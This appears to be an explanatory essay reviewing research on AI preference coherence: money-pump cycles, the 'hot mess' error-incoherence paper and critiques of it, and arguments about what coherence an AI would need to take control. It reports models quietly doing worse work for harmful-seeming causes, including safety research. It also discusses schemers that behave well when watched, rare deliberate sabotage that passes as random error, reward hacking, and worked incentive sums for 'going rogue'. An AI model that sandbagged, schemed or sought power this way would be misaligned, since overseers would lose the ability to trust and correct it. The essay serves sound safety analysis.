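A model can also rank options consistently but be inconsistent about how much more one is worth than another. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how much a person would pay for various items. If the person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, they should be indifferent between the first item and the second plus $10. The researchers found that no single utility function could faithfully summarise the models' estimates. The estimates were of somebody else's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

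### How far to trust the measurements

Because the ladder test could be criticized as too strict, Ajayi and colleagues also measured how closely each curve resembled one that moved in a single direction. The average R² was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect fit. For about 95% of ladders, a step's position also helped predict choices that the researchers had held back. Most failures therefore seem to be local dips in a sensible overall pattern. This supports the claim that models are imperfectly coherent, but not the stronger suggestion that they have no stable values.

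The test is also too lenient in that flat curves pass. A model that always chose the comparison statement would have a win rate of zero at every step and a perfect score. Opus 4.6, which scored highest, had notably flat curves on average. With reasoning on, more of the GPT-5.4 curves passed but fewer had a significant trend, so part of the improvement may come from a weaker response to the differences between steps.

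Another weakness is that AI models did much of the quality control. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 judged whether the ladders were in the right order and whether each step changed only the intended property. Only 9 of the 146 ladders passed the second check outright, while 22 failed and 115 were inconclusive. The researchers kept the inconclusive ones unless they failed another check. Unintended changes matter because a model could reasonably like an "improved" hospital less if it also costs taxpayers more.

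The direct comparisons resolve most of this worry. A model that prefers the improved hospital overall has already taken any extra cost into account, so it contradicts itself if it then favors the improved hospital less than the original when each is compared with the park. This is true whether or not GPT-5.5 would share the model's preference. The differences between subjects are less certain because they rest on few ladders. With reasoning on, models passed 89% of curves about life and species (four ladders) but only 39% of those about personal freedom (three ladders).

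Both studies used forced choices, which produce a ranking whether or not the model has a preference. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often pick the same letter whichever option comes first. GPT-4o, for example, always answered "A" when choosing between $3,000 and a car, but consistently chose the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000. They concluded that always answering "A" was GPT-4o's way of expressing indifference. They averaged over both orders to turn such answers into a 50–50 split, which made the utilities fit much better.

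That is a good reason not to treat every order effect as irrational, but the averaging hides the difference between indifference and a preferential gap, which is the distinction that matters most for Thornley's argument. If GPT-4o is indifferent between the car and $3,000, it should choose $3,100 over the car. If it keeps answering "A" in both orders for every amount between, say, $2,500 and $3,500, it has a preferential gap. Both cases appear in the data as a 50–50 split. Mazeika and colleagues take the growing decisiveness of larger models as a sign of completeness. It does suggest that ties and gaps together become rarer, but it can't show which of the two remain.

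### Are cycles unavoidable?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that language models will always have some cycles because of how they produce text. A language model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and its output depends on those probabilities. In Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, the example is a model that is unsure which of several preference orderings fits the text so far:

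| Ordering, best first | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

When asked to choose between A and B, the model gives A a probability of 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Likewise, it gives B 0.6 against C, and C 0.6 against A. If it always outputs the likelier answer, it chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and will pay a small amount for each swap. The board that decided by majority vote had cyclic preferences for the same reason. If the model picks answers at random according to their probabilities, as chatbots usually do, two orderings are enough to produce a cycle.

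Goldstein concludes that more computing power will not remove the problem, because a model that predicts words will never become certain of a single continuation. This is a convincing argument against perfect coherence, but we can infer little from it about how common cycles will be. That depends on how evenly the probability is spread across the orderings. If the first ordering had a probability of 0.9, the model would always choose according to it, and there would be no cycle in this example. Since larger models are more decisive, the remaining cycles could become too rare to matter.

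Goldstein also accepts that the argument applies mainly when each question starts a new conversation. Within one conversation, the model can see its earlier choices and make later ones fit them. This resembles Thornley's policy of remembering the options an agent has turned down. An agent that works on a task for a day, with a record of its actions, may therefore be harder to exploit than its answers to separate questions suggest. That weakens Goldstein's suggestion that people could use money pumps to take resources from dangerous AI systems.

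Goldstein later helped measure how common the cycles are. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, had 20 models choose between pairs of tasks and then do the task they chose. When the tasks were Quora-style questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). This replicates the main trend in *Utility Engineering* with choices that had at least a small consequence.

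Position bias accounts for some of this correlation. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis without the six models that most strongly favoured one position on the page, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For a set of professional tasks, the correlation without such models was only −0.25. Wang and colleagues prefer the results with all the models, because a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair if we want to know whether someone could exploit the model, but the weaker figures are more informative about whether capability brings more definite values.

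### From preferences to behaviour

The preferences Wang and colleagues found were mostly mundane. Models were more likely to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This aversion to tedium was stronger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions to which the honest answer would be unwelcome. Nobody asked for these preferences, and they persist across many separate choices, so they have something in common with standing goals. But preferring to avoid a tedious task is different from working to make such tasks rarer in the world.

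Models were also given "free time" with a web browser and a computer to run programs on. More capable models did more with it. Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. Each session lasted at most ten turns, which is too short to reveal any long-term aim.

Most other studies have relied on what models say they value, which can be a poor guide to what they choose. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) compares how two models ranked 16 values when asked directly with the ranking implied by the actions they chose in risky dilemmas. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With only 16 values, neither figure is clearly different from zero, so the stated rankings do not appear to have predicted the choices. Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked but gave it high priority when choosing actions.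 The choices were more consistent than the statements, which suggests that researchers should pay more attention to what models choose than to what they say they value.

Even these actions were imaginary, and Wang and colleagues make the same criticism of *Alignment Revisited* (2025). In that paper, models gave an opinion about sacrificing one person to save five, then had to imagine controlling a runaway trolley. A model has little reason to believe the trolley exists, so its answer may be just another stated preference.

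Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the utilities fitted to a model's choices affect how well it performs tasks. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. If a model cared about outcomes in that way, it might work harder for some people than for others.

Zhou and Ackerman first repeated the measurement on seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting, so the models' choices were indeed consistent. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a supposed competition. The prompts said that if the work won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of some nationality from a terminal illness. The outcome came from the top third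 of the model's own ranking in some prompts and from the bottom third in others. A panel of AI judges compared the resulting texts without knowing which outcome each had been written for.

| Comparison | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urged to do well against not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" against told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
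| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The second shows that the models could have done better work and that the judges would have noticed. Offering outcomes with a larger difference in utility had no effect, and neither did letting the models reason before writing essays.

One possible explanation is that the models did not believe in the sponsor. But they did worse work for harmful causes, so they were not ignoring the stated consequences. Another explanation is that developers train models to do good work regardless of who benefits, as a professional translator would. In that case, a model might have real preferences and set them aside while working. For someone who wants useful work from AI, that would be almost as reassuring as a model with no such preferences. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, and in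 every task a model could bring about its preferred outcome only by writing well.

Language models' preferences may show up more in their advice than in their effort on tasks. Zhou and Ackerman describe an earlier study by Slama and colleagues (2026), which found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model with a consistent ranking of outcomes can therefore influence people who ask it for recommendations, even if it never pursues those outcomes itself.

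The drop in quality for harmful causes is a more immediate problem for safety research, because some of that research looks harmful out of context. For example, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 in environments that encourage reward hacking to understand the danger. A model helping with such an experiment might do slightly worse work without refusing or saying that it had done so, so researchers would have to check the quality of the work themselves.

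## Random and systematic errors in more capable models

An AI system with the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same direction each time, whereas a confused system may fail differently on every attempt. Sohl-Dickstein expects confusion to be the more typical failure of very intelligent AI. The "hot mess theory of intelligence" holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

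### The 2023 survey

The first evidence for this theory was the survey in which colleagues ranked 60 entities. Fourteen researchers with backgrounds in neuroscience, machine learning or both took part. Four of them listed machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people then ranked the entities by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. To avoid influencing the results, Sohl-Dickstein shuffled the lists and did not tell the raters the hypothesis.

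Entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The pattern appeared separately among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models. Raters also considered the models far less coherent than living creatures of similar intelligence.

The main objection is that simple behaviour is easier to describe by a single goal. Lauro Langosco gave the example of a ball rolling down a hill, which is well described as minimising its potential energy, though this doesn't show that the ball is good at achieving goals. Another commenter imagined an oak tree and a rat, each in a box with a lever that dispenses water. The thirsty rat might learn to pull the lever and the oak never will, but the oak may still seem more coherent because a simpler model describes it. Sohl-Dickstein had raised a similar possibility, that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones but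 people understand less of what crows do.

The sample of organisations is also biased, because people tend to list famous ones. An organisation can become famous by being clever or by being single-minded, and one that is neither will probably stay obscure. Among famous organisations, the cleverer ones would then tend to be less single-minded, even if the two traits were unrelated in general.

*Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* concludes that the survey is only weak evidence against catastrophic risk, because the sample was small, the coherence rankings were probably inaccurate and the trend could break down in more intelligent systems. It also questions the original essay's claim that incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development and so would not take people by surprise. A very clever and coherent system could pretend to be less coherent than it was.

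Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and hoped that researchers would replace the opinions with objective measurements. *The Hot Mess of AI* was an attempt to do that.

### Splitting error into two parts

A single failure cannot show whether an error is random or systematic. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes a customer who bought a full-fare ticket to a family funeral after relying on advice from Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement discounts. To find out whether the chatbot consistently misunderstood the policy or made a one-off mistake, someone would have to ask it the same question many times.

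Alexander Hägele, Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues did this with a range of tasks in *The Hot Mess of AI* (January 2026). They divided each model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely the individual answers scatter around that average. Here are two made-up models:

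| | Bias² | Variance | Total error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.01 | 0.9 |

Model 2 is more "incoherent" but far better, with a twentieth of Model 1's total error and a hundredth of its systematic error.

In programming tasks, the error-incoherence is the chance that another attempt would pass a failed test picked at random. For example, if a model's code passes a particular test in 70% of attempts, the error is 0.3, the bias² is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. The error-incoherence is therefore 0.21 ÷ 0.3 = 0.7, which is also the chance that a fresh attempt would pass.

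The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of open Chinese models, all from summer 2025 or earlier. The models answered multiple-choice questions on advanced science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), worked on real software problems (SWE-bench), and answered questions about behaviour relevant to AI risk, such as whether they would accept being switched off. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times. For GPQA and MMLU, the researchers also varied the sample questions that came before the real one, so some of the variance in those results reflects sensitivity to context.

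Forcing an unsure model to choose one answer could make it look more erratic than it is. The researchers therefore also let the leading models give a probability for each option, and the results were much the same.

### Longer reasoning and less consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues sorted questions by how long a model reasoned about them and found that error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. In SWE-bench, it rose with the number of actions. Open-ended questions about AI risk have no single right answer, so the researchers converted the answers into lists of numbers representing their meaning and measured how much these varied. The answers generally varied more when the reasoning was longer. In one of the most extreme cases, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between two opposite answers on almost every attempt.

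On GPQA, both systematic error and random error (variance) grew as the reasoning got longer, and variance grew faster, so error-incoherence rose. One commenter thought the main result was trivial, because everyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. The result may be unsurprising, but it does not follow from that fact alone, because mistakes are not always random. A model that lacks some piece of knowledge may give the same wrong answer every time, and if harder questions had mainly exposed gaps of this kind, error-incoherence would have fallen.

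Difficulty could still explain the connection with length. To check this, the researchers split the attempts at each question at the median length of reasoning. Accuracy was similar in the two halves, but errors were considerably less consistent in the longer half.

A second critic argued that this comparison doesn't settle the matter either, because for many questions a short argument can plausibly support only one or two of the options, while a long argument can support any of them. The nature of the question would then explain why longer attempts reach a wider range of answers, even if reasoning for longer doesn't make a model erratic.

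Another of the paper's results supports this caution. When the researchers gave models a larger reasoning budget, errors became slightly more consistent for every model except Sonnet 4. If longer reasoning caused the inconsistency, a larger budget should have made errors less consistent. It seems more likely that models reason for unusually long when they are already having trouble with a question. Either way, long reasoning is a useful warning sign for users, but shortening it may not help.

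### Mixed results for larger models

The connection between error-incoherence and model size is much less clear. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model took to answer them, then tested smaller versions on the same questions. Larger models had less bias and less variance in every group. Variance fell faster than bias on easy questions, so the remaining errors became more consistent as models grew. On the hardest questions, bias fell slightly faster, so they became less consistent, although that trend was noisy.

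Suppose a small model has a bias² and a variance of 0.10 each, and a larger model halves the bias² to 0.05. If the variance falls to 0.02, as it might on easy questions, error-incoherence falls from 0.5 to 0.29. If the variance falls only to 0.08, error-incoherence rises to 0.62, although the larger model's total error is lower in both cases.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, LessWrong user RobertM accused the paper of selective emphasis. Its abstract stressed that larger models were more incoherent in several settings, but in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Google's Gemma 3 models, it fell with size in four of the five groups of questions and rose slightly in the hardest. For Meta's Llama 3 models, it did not rise with size even on the hardest MMLU questions.

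Sohl-Dickstein replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments, since two of the paper's three main comparisons showed a clear rise with intelligence. But one of those two was the 2023 survey, which recorded opinions about a different kind of coherence, and the other used very small models that the researchers built for the purpose. RobertM's reading fits the evidence better for language models that people actually use.

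### The synthetic optimiser

The small models had to imitate an optimiser, a process that moves step by step towards the best value of something. Hägele and colleagues ran an ordinary program that descended a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions from 20,000 starting points. They wrote each position and step as a string of digits and trained the small models to predict the next step. The largest of these had about 5 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with 32 billion for the largest Qwen3 model in the study. Each small model then took 2,048 steps without the program from each of 4,096 starting points.

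Larger models finished closer to the bottom of the bowl, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably. If this were true of AI in general, it would be good news, because a system would know what people wanted before it was good at pursuing long-term goals.

RobertM objected that the small models had a high bias because they lacked ability, not because they had a different goal. The details support this objection. The smaller models eventually lost the right path and got stuck, which reduced their variance. The measure then counted being stuck in the wrong place as systematic error, although no model had been aiming for it. The variance in this experiment was also unusual because the models always gave their most likely output, so it came from the different starting points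 and not from repeated attempts at the same problem.

Sohl-Dickstein answered that trends in small models often continue in much larger ones, and that he trusts such measurements more than thought experiments about superintelligence. That policy is reasonable in general, but these models saw only one objective during training, so the experiment cannot show which goal a model would learn if its training data was consistent with several.

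### Are language models naturally optimisers?

The experiments do not explain why errors should become less consistent as a model works for longer, but *The Hot Mess of AI* offers two reasons to expect it. The first is that language models are dynamical systems, not optimisers. A dynamical system is anything whose state changes step by step according to a rule. A language model is one because it repeatedly adds a piece of text and takes in the result. An optimiser is a special kind of dynamical system whose steps lead towards one target.

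The paper argues that optimisers of any fixed objective are a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems. A more capable model has more possible states and actions, so making it behave like an optimiser should be harder. Similarly, if someone drew a random arrow on every square of a map to show a walker where to go next, the arrows would hardly ever lead to the same village from every square, and this would be even less likely on a bigger map.

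RobertM replied with an answer written by Claude Opus 4.5. Systems that produce grammatical English are also a vanishingly small part of all dynamical systems, yet language models produce it all the time. Developers train systems rather than choosing them at random, and they are working hard to train ones that can solve difficult problems over long periods.

Sohl-Dickstein agreed with Claude's answer and said the point was that developers have to work for almost every interesting property, including this one. The argument is then sound but modest. It is a reason not to assume that a language model pursues a goal by default, but it is not a reason to think that training a model to pursue a goal consistently will be harder than training it to pursue the right goal. The type of failure depends on which of these developers achieve first.

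The second reason is that random errors accumulate over a long task unless something corrects them. Systematic errors accumulate too, and in the simplest case they do so faster. Suppose a walker drifts 1 cm to the right with every step and also stumbles about 10 cm to one side or the other at random. After 100 steps, the drift adds up to 100 cm. The stumbles partly cancel out and typically add up to about 100 cm, so error-incoherence is 0.5. After 400 steps, the drift is 400 cm and the stumbles come to about 200 cm, so error-incoherence falls to 200² ÷ (200² + 400²) = 0.2.

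Simple accumulation would therefore make errors more consistent in longer tasks, but the experiments found the opposite. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) suggests a possible explanation. It compared repeated attempts at the same tasks by 11 families of models and found that successful attempts tend to use tools in similar ways. Because models choose their words partly at random, even a capable agent can gradually drift away from this pattern. If each departure makes the next one more likely, random errors would grow much faster than they would through simple accumulation.

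### Averaging several attempts

Averaging repeated answers can reduce random errors. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the probabilities in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers in a group, while the bias stayed the same. If we average nine attempts by Model 2 in the table above, its variance falls from 0.009 to 0.001, its total error from 0.01 to 0.002, and its error-incoherence from 0.9 to 0.5.

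Error-incoherence depends on both the model and how people use it. The researchers point out that averaging over several attempts is often impractical for agents, which can't take back an email or restore a permanently deleted file. But an agent could still draft several plans and compare them before acting. Inconsistent errors are also easier to notice, since two attempts that disagree cannot both be right. If a model makes the same mistake every time, its attempts will agree, which may give people false confidence.

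### Deliberate misbehaviour that looks random

RobertM's most serious complaint is that the measure has little to do with the coherence that matters in arguments about AI risk. Those arguments concern whether a system can pursue an outcome effectively, not what share of its remaining errors is random. In particular, RobertM thinks the paper ignores deceptive schemers, AI systems that behave well when watched and pursue their own goals when they can get away with it.

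Sohl-Dickstein replied that a schemer's errors would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome that people did not want. This is right if the test includes the situations in which the schemer misbehaves. If it behaves well throughout the test, there is no error to split into bias and variance.

Another problem is that the measure can classify deliberate misbehaviour as random error when it is rare. Suppose a model deliberately sabotages one in a thousand attempts at a task and does the rest perfectly. Its bias² is 0.001² = 0.000001 and its variance is about 0.001, so its error-incoherence is 0.999, or almost entirely random, even if the sabotage served the same goal every time. RobertM had used nearly the same figures to ask why a high score should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein answered that such a model would at least not pursue its unwanted goals consistently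 over time or across copies. That would be reassuring if the failures were unrelated, but the score does not measure whether they are.

A commenter added that variation can also be a sign of skill. The best strategy in some games is to choose at random, as a good poker player does with some bluffs.

David Johnston, who also commented on the critique, made the best case for the measure's relevance. Many arguments for danger assume that AI will become good at achieving outcomes in general before it acquires the right goal. Such a system should make consistent errors, because it would be able to achieve its goal and would usually have no reason to vary its behaviour. For example, one AI agent learned to run to the right in a video game instead of going for the coin. If the errors of powerful models were mostly inconsistent, that would be some evidence against the assumption. Johnston still regards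 the paper as extremely weak evidence about AI much more capable than today's. That seems right, because the models it tested mostly failed to find correct answers, and few of them had any opportunity to pursue a goal of their own.

### How the wording changed

One of the paper's authors accepted that the word "coherence" had caused much of the confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The study did not measure how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within a single attempt are related. Sohl-Dickstein apologised for the accompanying blog post, which the team had written much more hastily than the paper.

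The revised post uses the term "error incoherence" and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent. The original said that language models are dynamical systems, not optimisers, while the revision says only that they are "natively" so. The revision also calls the results "a piece of evidence", rather than "evidence", that future failures may look like industrial accidents. It now says that the method needs a well-defined target, which limits what it can show about open-ended or hidden goals.

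The revised paper uses "error-incoherence" in many places, but its abstract still says "incoherence." Its conclusion still predicts that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably be inconsistent and unrelated to any stable goal. The experiments support a narrower claim, that on tasks with a known right answer, the models' errors became less consistent as their work got longer. Neither critic disputes this, although the models tested are now more than a year old.

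### Consistent failures in newer agents

Newer agents are still inconsistent, but most of their failures may not be random. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested agents repeatedly on the same 50 tasks and found that results varied between runs on 18% to 46% of them, depending on the model. Sonnet, the least stable model, also attempted a larger set of 87 tasks five times each. It passed 12 every time, passed another 12 only some of the time, and failed the other 63 every time.

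Sonnet passed 19.3% of all attempts, so it failed about 70 of the 87 tasks in a typical round, including the 63 it never passed. This means about nine in ten of its failures were on tasks where retrying did not help. A fresh attempt would have turned at most about one failure in 20 into a pass, which corresponds to an error-incoherence of at most 0.05. The tasks were not sorted by length, so these figures do not contradict the trend with length, but they are evidence against the blog post's more general statement that variance dominates errors on long tasks.

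An agent could also fail a task every time but in a different way each time, which a pass-or-fail score would hide. *Capable but Unreliable* looked at the agents' paths as well as their results. On tasks that a model always failed, it tended to take the same wrong path, which suggests it lacked some ability. The paths varied most on tasks that the model sometimes passed. Making agents more reliable would therefore mainly improve their results on tasks they can already sometimes pass.

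Some systematic errors come from the training objective rather than a lack of ability. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what people wanted. They believe the second part was negligible in their tasks, where the objective was to get the right answer. They worry that it would come to dominate where developers specify the objective badly, because the other errors shrink as models become more capable. Reward hacking is an error of this kind. A more capable model would exploit a flawed scoring system more reliably, so its failures would be more consistent.

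## How much coherence an AI would need to take control

People break resolutions, change their minds and lose track of what they were doing, yet some still carry out elaborate crimes. An AI with random lapses or conflicting motives could therefore be dangerous. How consistent it would have to be to take control depends on what that involves.

### Carlsmith's conditions

Carlsmith sets out the conditions on an AI's agency, motivation and incentives under which it would "go rogue", meaning seek power in ways people did not intend. He doesn't say how much consistency each condition requires, but his definitions imply roughly the following.

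| Condition | What it requires | Consistency needed |
|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning | The AI compares plans, and the plan it picks drives its behaviour | Only on the occasion in question |
| Agency: execution | It carries out the plan it chose | Enough to last until the plan succeeds |
| Agency: awareness | It considers plans that involve going rogue | Very little |
| Motivation: outcomes | It cares at least a little about some result in the world | One such motive among many |
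| Motivation: time | That motive reaches far enough ahead for power to be useful | The motive must last as long as the plan |
| Incentive | Going rogue looks better overall than the best alternative | The balance of motives must favour the plan whenever the AI could still drop it |

None of these conditions requires a single consistent utility function, and Carlsmith says he does not assume one.

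Execution depends most on coherence over time. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, an earlier version of the argument, explains that the AI must not later adopt a conflicting priority that makes the plan fail. People often fail at this, for instance when they resolve to go to the gym and then stop going. How much a lapse matters depends on the plan. Someone who skips a third of their gym visits will still get fitter, but a burglar who forgets their gloves once may go to prison. An AI that had to stay hidden for a year would need to be far more consistent than one that needed an hour to copy itself to a computer outside its developers' control.

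Carlsmith thinks current AI agents already meet the conditions on planning, execution and outcomes, at least weakly. The 2026 incidents, in which Claude models pursued an assigned target for many hours, are consistent with this. He is less sure whether agents consider rogue plans and whether they care about outcomes far enough in the future. Customers will want some AI systems to pursue aims over years, such as helping a company grow, but Carlsmith sees no strong commercial reason to build one that cares about the future without limit.

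### When going rogue is worth it

Conflicting motives matter most for incentives. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could hack her company's payment system and steal $10 million. She weighs how happy she is in her job, how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, and how bad it would be to get caught. For an AI, he calls these satisfaction, ambition, inhibition and failure aversion.

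Suppose her job is worth 10 to her and the money 40, but the lying and stealing would cost her 15, and failure would be worth −30 in all. With an even chance of success, the theft is worth 0.5 × (40 − 15) + 0.5 × (−30) = −2.5, so she stays honest. She would need a chance of about 73% before the theft was worth more than her job. But if she were certain to succeed, and found a method that didn't trouble her conscience, she would steal even if the money were worth only 11 to her. (Carlsmith's own framework doesn't need exact sums like these, only an agent that gives likelier outcomes more weight.)

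The more easily an AI could take control, and the more ways it had of doing so, the less ambition it would need to try. Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument for AI risk relies on an extreme case, a superintelligence that could take over the world very easily by many routes. Such a system would hardly need to worry about failure, and could probably find a route that its inhibitions allowed. An AI of intermediate capability would have to take real risks and do things it was averse to, so competing motives could hold it back.

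Random variation is less reassuring than this sort of conflict. Suppose a model's motives favour going rogue in one conversation out of 100,000. If it has a million conversations a day, that will happen about ten times a day. The copy of the model in each of those conversations would still have to carry out its plan, probably without help from the others. Random variation therefore gives some protection against long plans, but little against quick, irreversible acts.

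### Why the pressure towards goals might stop short

In her exchange with Shah, Grace described a pressure that could turn weak goals into stronger ones. Grace (2022) adds in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that this pressure has a finite strength and that an AI becomes dangerous only at some level of goal-directedness. Nobody has measured that strength or that level, so the pressure might be too weak to make AI dangerously goal-directed.

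Exact utility maximisation takes too much computation for any physical system, so Grace calls every real goal-seeker a "pseudo-agent". Pseudo-agents range from an ordinary thermostat to one that would upgrade the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep a room at 68 degrees. A system closer to the ordinary thermostat could still be useful. Grace imagines a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if in the hallway, move north". It would keep the house tidy without looking for new ways to do so, and no rule would lead it to think about improving itself.

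If strong maximisers do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, customers may prefer less agentic systems, just as many employers prefer staff who follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways. Grace accepts that the market would still choose more agency than is good for society, because other people bear some of the harm. She also finds people alarmingly close to maximisers, even though they may not be very far along the range of possible agency, so the dangerous level of agency may not be high.

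She described an economy that mainly wanted systems like GPT, which transform an input without trying to bring anything about. That illustration is now dated, because companies sell agents that work for days. She also described AI systems that make strategic plans for Walmart's profits without trying to control everything that might affect those profits. That is still a fair description of most agents on sale.

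In *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), the LessWrong user DragonGod goes further and suspects that strong coherence is an unnatural form for intelligence. A strongly coherent system chooses every action to maximise the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. Like Soares, DragonGod draws evidence from evolution. Animals came to value play, friendship and love for their own sake, each in particular circumstances, and training may likewise give AI habits that depend on context.

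DragonGod calls this low-confidence speculation. The history of evolution is good evidence that selecting for something need not produce a maximiser of it. But Soares concluded from the same history that AI will want things nobody intended, and the two claims are compatible.

Amodei reached a similar view from experience with language models. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he rejects the assumption that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". He says models pick up a vast range of humanlike motives and personas from the human writing in their training data, and that later training mostly selects among these. Training can also teach a model how to carry out a task, so it doesn't have to work out its methods from the goal alone, which might lead it to seek power.

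Amodei thinks that catastrophe is not inevitable, but that it could come about in many ways without a general drive for power. He expects some of a model's strange behaviours to be coherent and persistent, increasingly so as models take on longer tasks, and some to be destructive. For example, a model might decide that it is in a video game and has to defeat all the other players, or take an argument about animal rights so far that it wants to exterminate people.

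### Whether many motives make a difference

Yudkowsky replied that the number of things a superintelligence wants is irrelevant. One that wanted paperclips and staples would do the same damage as one that wanted only paperclips. Writers use a single goal because it is easier to explain. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes this reply in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, adds that power helps with any set of goals it doesn't directly contradict. He also expects a sufficiently advanced AI to outgrow its psychological complexity, much as people do within a field they master. That comparison is weak, because a chess grandmaster may play with few quirks and still have the usual conflicting motives away from the board.

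Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI with a huge mix of preferences will probably have at least one that nothing can fully satisfy, so it could always satisfy that preference slightly better with more matter and energy. Carlsmith answers in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* that this gives the AI some ambition, but not necessarily enough to outweigh its inhibitions and the risk of failure.

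Yudkowsky is right about motives to produce things, because wanting staples as well as paperclips just adds another use for steel. A motive not to lie is different, since it rules out some ways of getting the steel. The kind of motive therefore matters more than the number. Carlsmith wants AI to check whether each action follows the instructions and reject any that doesn't. An agent with a similar rule against lying would refuse to lie now even if refusing meant it would tell five lies later. That looks inconsistent to anyone who describes the agent as minimising lies, but it is what would make the agent trustworthy in the present.

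Such rules can fail if a capable AI finds a harmful route they don't cover, or if they have too little weight. If people make the rules absolute, the AI may become too cautious to be useful.

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes gives a better reason than Mowshowitz does to expect humanlike motives to disappear. He agrees that today's language models are not ruthless, and thinks this is because they get their abilities mainly by imitating people. But he expects superintelligence to depend on searching for whatever actions bring about a desired result. He thinks such a search tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying" unless programmers prevent it, which he says nobody yet knows how to do.

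Byrnes accepts that people pursue results without being ruthless, which he attributes to their evolved social instincts. One commenter asked why a model that starts by imitating people couldn't keep something like those instincts while reinforcement learning makes it more capable. The dispute is then about how much of the model's original character survives further training. Developers can measure this during training, at least for models that don't hide their character.

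### Messy systems with a lot of power

Some critics of the hot mess theory think coherence is the wrong thing to argue about. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, suggested defining "general competence" as intelligence multiplied by coherence and replacing "intelligence" with it in the usual arguments for AI risk. He thinks the arguments would still hold, because less coherent systems would struggle to compete in the marketplace as well as to take over the world, so developers will select for general competence.

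Useful work and taking control may need different kinds of coherence. Kokotajlo's view implies that incoherence makes an AI safer only by making it less useful, which assumes that both need the same kind. A consultancy might complete 10,000 excellent week-long projects for clients with opposing interests, and doing each one well would not give it a plan of its own. Developers have strong reasons to select for coherence within a task, but much weaker reasons to select for a goal that all the tasks share.

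Kokotajlo also rejected Sohl-Dickstein's claim that researchers in this field generally expect AI to be more coherent than people. He was planning for AI about as messy as people, at least at first, and hoped to use it to end the most dangerous period.

Langosco similarly objected that misalignment risk requires a system to pursue some objectives, but that these need not be simple or easy to understand. He suggested asking how much influence a system has on its surroundings. Another commenter pointed out that people kill vast numbers of amoebas when they pour bleach down a drain. Amoebas may well be more coherent than people, but this doesn't protect them, and people can destroy them without planning to.

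Kaarel, a LessWrong contributor, compares humanity's position to that of an ant colony. If someone more capable than the ants lives next to the colony and has opinions about how things should be, the ants' opinions will probably not matter for long. The neighbour doesn't need one overriding purpose for this to happen, and might want a patio one year and a vegetable bed the next.

People came to dominate other species even though their aims conflicted and no one carried out a plan to do so. They accumulated tools, knowledge and institutions over many generations, which made up for the inconsistency of individuals. An AI population that works quickly and passes on what it learns might take control in a similar way.

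But ants did not train people, choose people's tools or monitor how people used them. Developers can do all of this with AI, at least for now. The anthill comparison is therefore a good argument against relying on an AI's incoherence once people have lost those advantages, but a weaker argument that they will lose them.

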